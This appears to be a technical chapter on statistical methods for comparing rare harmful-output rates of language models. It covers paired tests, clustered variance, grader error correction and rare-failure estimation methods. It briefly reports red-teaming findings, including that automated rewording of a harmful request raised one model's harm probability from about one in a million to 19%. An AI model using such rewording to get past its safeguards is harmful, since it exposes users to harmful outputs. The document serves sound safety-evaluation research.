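*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis for language models because it reduces the variance when two models tend to fail on the same prompts. For example, if A fails on two of 500 prompts and B fails on those two and four others, the standard error of the difference is 0.56 percentage points without pairing and 0.40 with it.

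Pairing does not reduce the standard error when A has no failures. In a paired version of Example 1 (0 failures in 500 outputs against 4 in 500), *u* = 4 and *v* = 0, and the paired and unpaired formulas both give a standard error of 0.40 points. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of a paired difference on many benchmarks is about the same as the variance of one model's own score. In Example 1, this rule gives the usual variance if the tester uses B's score and zero if she uses A's.

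*McNemar's test* uses only the discordant pairs. If the models are equally safe, each discordant pair is equally likely to go against A or B. Four pairs all go against B with probability 1/16, and all go against the same model with probability 1/8, so the exact two-sided *p*-value is 0.125. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact version too cautious and prefer the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.0625. The normal approximation compares (*u* − *v*)²/(*u* + *v*), which is 4 here, with the chi-squared distribution and gives 0.046. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the mid-*p* test instead of the approximation when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs.

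Example 1 therefore remains borderline. Tango's score interval, the paired counterpart of the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, runs from 0.03 to 2.04 points, the same as the unpaired interval.

### Changing the regression

When outputs share a prompt, modified least-squares regression needs a *clustered variance*, which adds up the weighted residuals from each prompt and then squares the sum. The ordinary robust variance squares each residual separately. When each model answers every prompt once, the clustered variance equals the discordant-pair formula above.

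The tester can also give every prompt its own coefficient. The estimated difference stays the same, but the basic robust variance (HC0) is half as large as it should be, because the prompt coefficients absorb half the variation. Clustering by prompt corrects this. In logistic regression, prompt coefficients bring back separation. The conditional version of the model estimates the odds ratio as *u*/*v*, which is 4/0 in Example 1.

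A third option is a hierarchical model of the prompt effects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that this model agrees with Miller's clustered formula if outputs are equally correlated in every cluster. If the correlation differs between clusters, the clustered formula still estimates the right variance, while the hierarchical model uses an average across clusters.

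Clustering cannot restore the variance missing from a zero-failure arm, because adding up A's zero residuals within each prompt gives zero again.

### Ten samples from each of 500 prompts

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is a cheap way to enlarge an evaluation, but the new outputs are not fully independent evidence about other prompts. Let *p* be the average failure rate over all the prompts that could have been in the test. The correlation between two outputs from the same prompt is

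ρ = (variance of the prompts' failure rates)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]

With *k* samples per prompt, the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than for the same number of independent outputs by the *design effect*:

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

The formula follows from Miller's split of the variance into two parts. Taking *k* samples per prompt divides the variance within prompts by *k* but leaves the variance between prompts unchanged.

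When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that a prompt that produced a failure will produce another on the next run. A tester can estimate ρ for B by rerunning the prompts on which B failed, but this doesn't work for a model with no observed failures.

In each row of the table, a model with an average failure rate of 0.3% answers 500 random prompts ten times each.

| How the failures are spread | ρ | Design effect | Chance of no failures in 5,000 outputs |
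|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.3% of the time | 0 | 1 | 0.00003% |
| 1% of prompts fail 30% of the time | 0.30 | 3.7 | 0.8% |
| 0.3% of prompts fail every time | 1 | 10 | 22% |

If a model produces no failures in 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts, and the outputs are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on its failure rate. If failures instead come from a few prompts that always fail, ten samples per prompt are no more informative than one, and the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. Results without failures cannot distinguish these two cases. The 0.6% bound is safe however the failures are spread across prompts, provided the prompts are a random sample of those the tester cares about.

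The smaller bound is still correct for a narrower question, the average failure rate on these same 500 prompts. Wang similarly distinguishes between noise from generating answers and noise from choosing questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the noise from generating them. Across many benchmarks, that noise was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers helped a lot. Those benchmarks mostly tested abilities such as mathematics and coding, and the balance between the two kinds of noise may be different for rare harmful outputs.

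Repeated sampling also affects how much evidence B's failures provide. Suppose A has no failures in 5,000 outputs and B has four. The clustered *z* statistic is about 2 if B's failures come from four different prompts, but only 1 if they all come from one prompt. The Python library *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs. If all four failures come from one prompt, about 37% of resamples would leave that prompt out.

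### A stress test with 100 samples per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and all four tested models produced failures.

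GPT-OSS and Gemma had nearly equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978, with three samples per prompt. They looked very different with 100 samples, and the size of the gap depended on how failure was defined.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful output, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

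Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability. However, extra sampling should not systematically lower a score, because the expected score is the same with three samples per prompt as with 100. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe output, half a point for a missing refusal and 0 for anything worse. Under this scoring, Gemma's results from 100 samples per prompt average about 0.88, which is too far below its three-sample score of 0.978 to be chance. The outputs may have been graded differently in the two stages.

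The large number of outputs can also make estimates look more precise than they are. Gemma's 5.4% failure rate has a standard error of 0.24 points if all 9,000 outputs are independent, but 2.4 points if each prompt always gives the same result. At temperature 0, the true standard error may be closer to 2.4 points. Broadwater treats outputs as independent when estimating failure rates but warns that this may understate the uncertainty. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater resamples prompts to get error bars.

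### How false positives can swamp real failures

So far, a failure has been any output that the grader marks as harmful. To study grading errors, a tester also needs the *harm rate* *h*, the probability that an output really is harmful. The grader marks a share *s* of the harmful outputs, which is its *sensitivity*. It also wrongly marks a share *f* of the harmless ones, its *false-positive rate*. Harmful outputs contribute *sh* to the failure rate and harmless ones contribute *f*(1 − *h*), so

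failure rate = *sh* + *f*(1 − *h*)

Suppose the harm rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. The failure rate is then 0.09% + 0.50%, or 0.59%, almost six times the harm rate. About 85% of the failures are grading mistakes, even though the grader correctly grades 99.5% of harmless outputs.

The next table shows what happens to a comparison, with a sensitivity of 90% for both models.

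| Harm rates, A and B | False-positive rates, A and B | Failure rates, A and B | True difference in harm | Difference in failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.5% and 0.5% | 0.59% and 0.68% | 0.10 points | 0.09 points |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.19% and 0.59% | 0 | 0.40 points |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.28% and 0.59% | −0.10 points | 0.31 points |

If the grader has the same error rates for both models, the false positives nearly cancel and the difference is multiplied by *s* − *f*. They still add noise and distort the risk ratio, which falls from 2 to 1.15 in the first row. If the error rates differ, the safer model can look more dangerous. This could happen, for example, if B's refusals discuss the harmful request at length while A's are a single sentence.

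Observing zero failures in an arm limits the rates of both false positives and detected harms, because the grader would have recorded either as a failure. It limits the rate of missed harms much less. For A in Example 1, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. The upper bound on the harm rate is 0.6%/*s*, where *s* is the grader's sensitivity. That is 0.67% for a grader with 90% sensitivity and 1.2% for one that misses half of the harmful outputs.

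### Correcting for grading errors

Solving the equation for *h* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect diagnostic tests:

*h* = (failure rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. They estimate *s* and *f* from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both people and the model have graded. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both this set and the evaluation. They add pseudo-counts to both, so a clean arm still contributes some variance.

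With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the corrected harm rates in Example 1 are −0.56% for A and 0.34% for B, a difference of 0.89 percentage points. If the tester first replaces A's impossible negative rate with zero, the difference falls to 0.34 points.

The correction also needs very precise estimates of the grader's error rates. If a grader wrongly marks 5 of 1,000 harmless outputs, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.2% to 1.2%, a range ten times as wide as a harm rate of 0.1%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where errors are far more common, about 200 calibration outputs are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, but such an interval would be useless for estimating a difference of 0.8 points.

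*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's harm rate is below a limit chosen in advance. It uses the equation above to convert this into a limit on the failure rate, then makes that limit stricter to allow for uncertainty about the grader. One of its main comparisons uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. If the limit were 1%, a model at the limit would have only about one harmful output among the 100 in the calibration set. With one harmful output, the estimated sensitivity would be either 0% or 100%, and the variance formula would give zero in both cases, as it does when an evaluation observes no failures.

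Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a form of shrinkage. They estimate the harm rate and the grader's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to 75% credible intervals from the calibration set. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence.

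When harm is rare, the restriction can lead the method to treat every failure in the evaluation as a grading mistake. If the grader marks none of 99 harmless calibration outputs as harmful, the allowed false-positive rates run from 0.13% to 2.1%. Even the lowest of these exceeds a harm rate of 0.1%, so false positives alone could account for all the failures.

None of these three papers focuses on comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, does, and shows how badly the correction can fail when two models share one calibration set. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the results were:

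| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same correction for both models made a wrong estimate much worse, because the grader was nearly useless on Gemma's answers and dividing by a small *s* − *f* magnifies any mismatch between the models. *PPI++* instead starts with an estimate from the human labels and adjusts it using the grader's marks, relying on them less when the grader is poor. It got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

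Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with intervals, and the difference between the models in *s* − *f*. Passing this check does not make the shared correction reliable. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two nearly equal models. PPI++ would not help if people and the grader both find no failures by A, because its estimate and the usual variance estimate would both be zero.

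When only four outputs are marked as failures, a person can read them all, ideally without knowing which model wrote each one, and remove the false positives. Missed harms take more work to find. If a reviewer reads 500 randomly chosen unmarked outputs and none is harmful, the harm rate among the remaining unmarked outputs could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three.

### Forecasting from each query's failure probability

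Shrinkage changes how testers use the failures they have observed, but it cannot show how often a model with no observed failures would fail. Several newer methods can, by measuring failure probabilities too small for ordinary testing to detect.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful output may still have a probability of one in a million. The method has three steps:

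1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, either by repeated sampling or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
3. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

Under the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Its base-10 logarithm rises from −6 to −4, so the constant is two thirds. The highest probability would then be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries (a logarithm of −2.7) and about 1.7% among 100,000 (−1.8).

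Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and they depend heavily on the ten highest-ranked queries. A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a danger is worth worrying about, but too coarse to compare models whose failure rates differ by a factor of two.

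Jones and colleagues came closest to comparing models when they used the forecasts to predict which of two Claude models would write the more effective attack within a fixed budget. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time. The method does not estimate a risk difference with a valid interval, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

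### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how many harmful outputs ordinary tests miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without using a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most-likely output | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
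|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are shares of requests, not failure rates, and they can only rise with more samples. They are also sensitive to false positives. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs as harmful, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples.

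To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, sample from this unsafe version, and give each output a weight:

weight = (probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe version. Its weight is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.001. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 50 such answers, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling from the original model would usually find none in 500 samples. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

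The method needs access to the model's weights, which usually rules out comparing a model with a competitor's closed one. The unsafe version must also produce every kind of harmful output that the original does, and often enough to appear in the sample. Otherwise, the estimate will usually be too low, and the data will not reveal the error.

Grading mistakes remain a problem. If the original model nearly always refuses but the unsafe version refuses only 10% of the time, refusals have weights of about 10. If the grader then wrongly marks one refusal in 500 samples as a failure, it adds 10/500, or 2 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

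### Extrapolating from a related model that fails more often

A method published in 2026 also uses a less safe variant of the model, but blends it with the original. At each step, it mixes the scores that the two models give to each possible next word or word fragment. Blends closer to the less safe variant fail often enough that the tester can measure their failure rates with relatively few samples. The tester plots the logarithm of the failure rate against the less safe variant's share of the blend, then extends a straight line to a share of zero to estimate the original model's failure rate.

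For example, suppose a blend with 60% of the unsafe variant fails 10% of the time, and one with 40% fails 1% of the time. The failure rate falls tenfold for every 20-point drop in the unsafe variant's share, so the forecast for the original model is 0.01%. Such forecasts are fragile because, with 100 samples per blend, the lower rate is based on a single failure, and a second would raise the forecast eightfold, to 0.08%. In practice, the method uses more blends, which makes the forecast less fragile.

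On a small open model, this method found the prompts that can produce rare failures with up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The experiment measured how well the method ranked prompts, not how accurately it estimated an average failure rate. No theory guarantees that the line stays straight, and the forecast could be far too low if the original model fails in ways the unsafe variant rarely does. The method also provides no valid interval for the difference between two models' failure rates.

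### Using rare-failure estimates to compare two models

Of the three approaches, importance sampling is the easiest to use to compare two models. A tester could estimate both models' failure probabilities on the same prompts, take the difference for each prompt, and average the differences. Miller's paired formula then gives a standard error for that average. A model with no failures in ordinary testing would have small positive estimates that vary between prompts, so it would contribute some variance instead of none.

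Angell and colleagues did not test such intervals, and the normal approximation may work badly because a few prompts can dominate the average. They had another language model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make the rewordings more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

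Suppose one prompt in 500 makes A fail 20% of the time and the rest almost never make it fail. A's average failure rate is about 0.04%, nearly all of it from those rare prompts. About 37% of random sets of 500 prompts would contain none of them, and the interval would then be far too narrow, however precisely the tester measured A's failure rate on each prompt. She needs more prompts rather than more samples per prompt.
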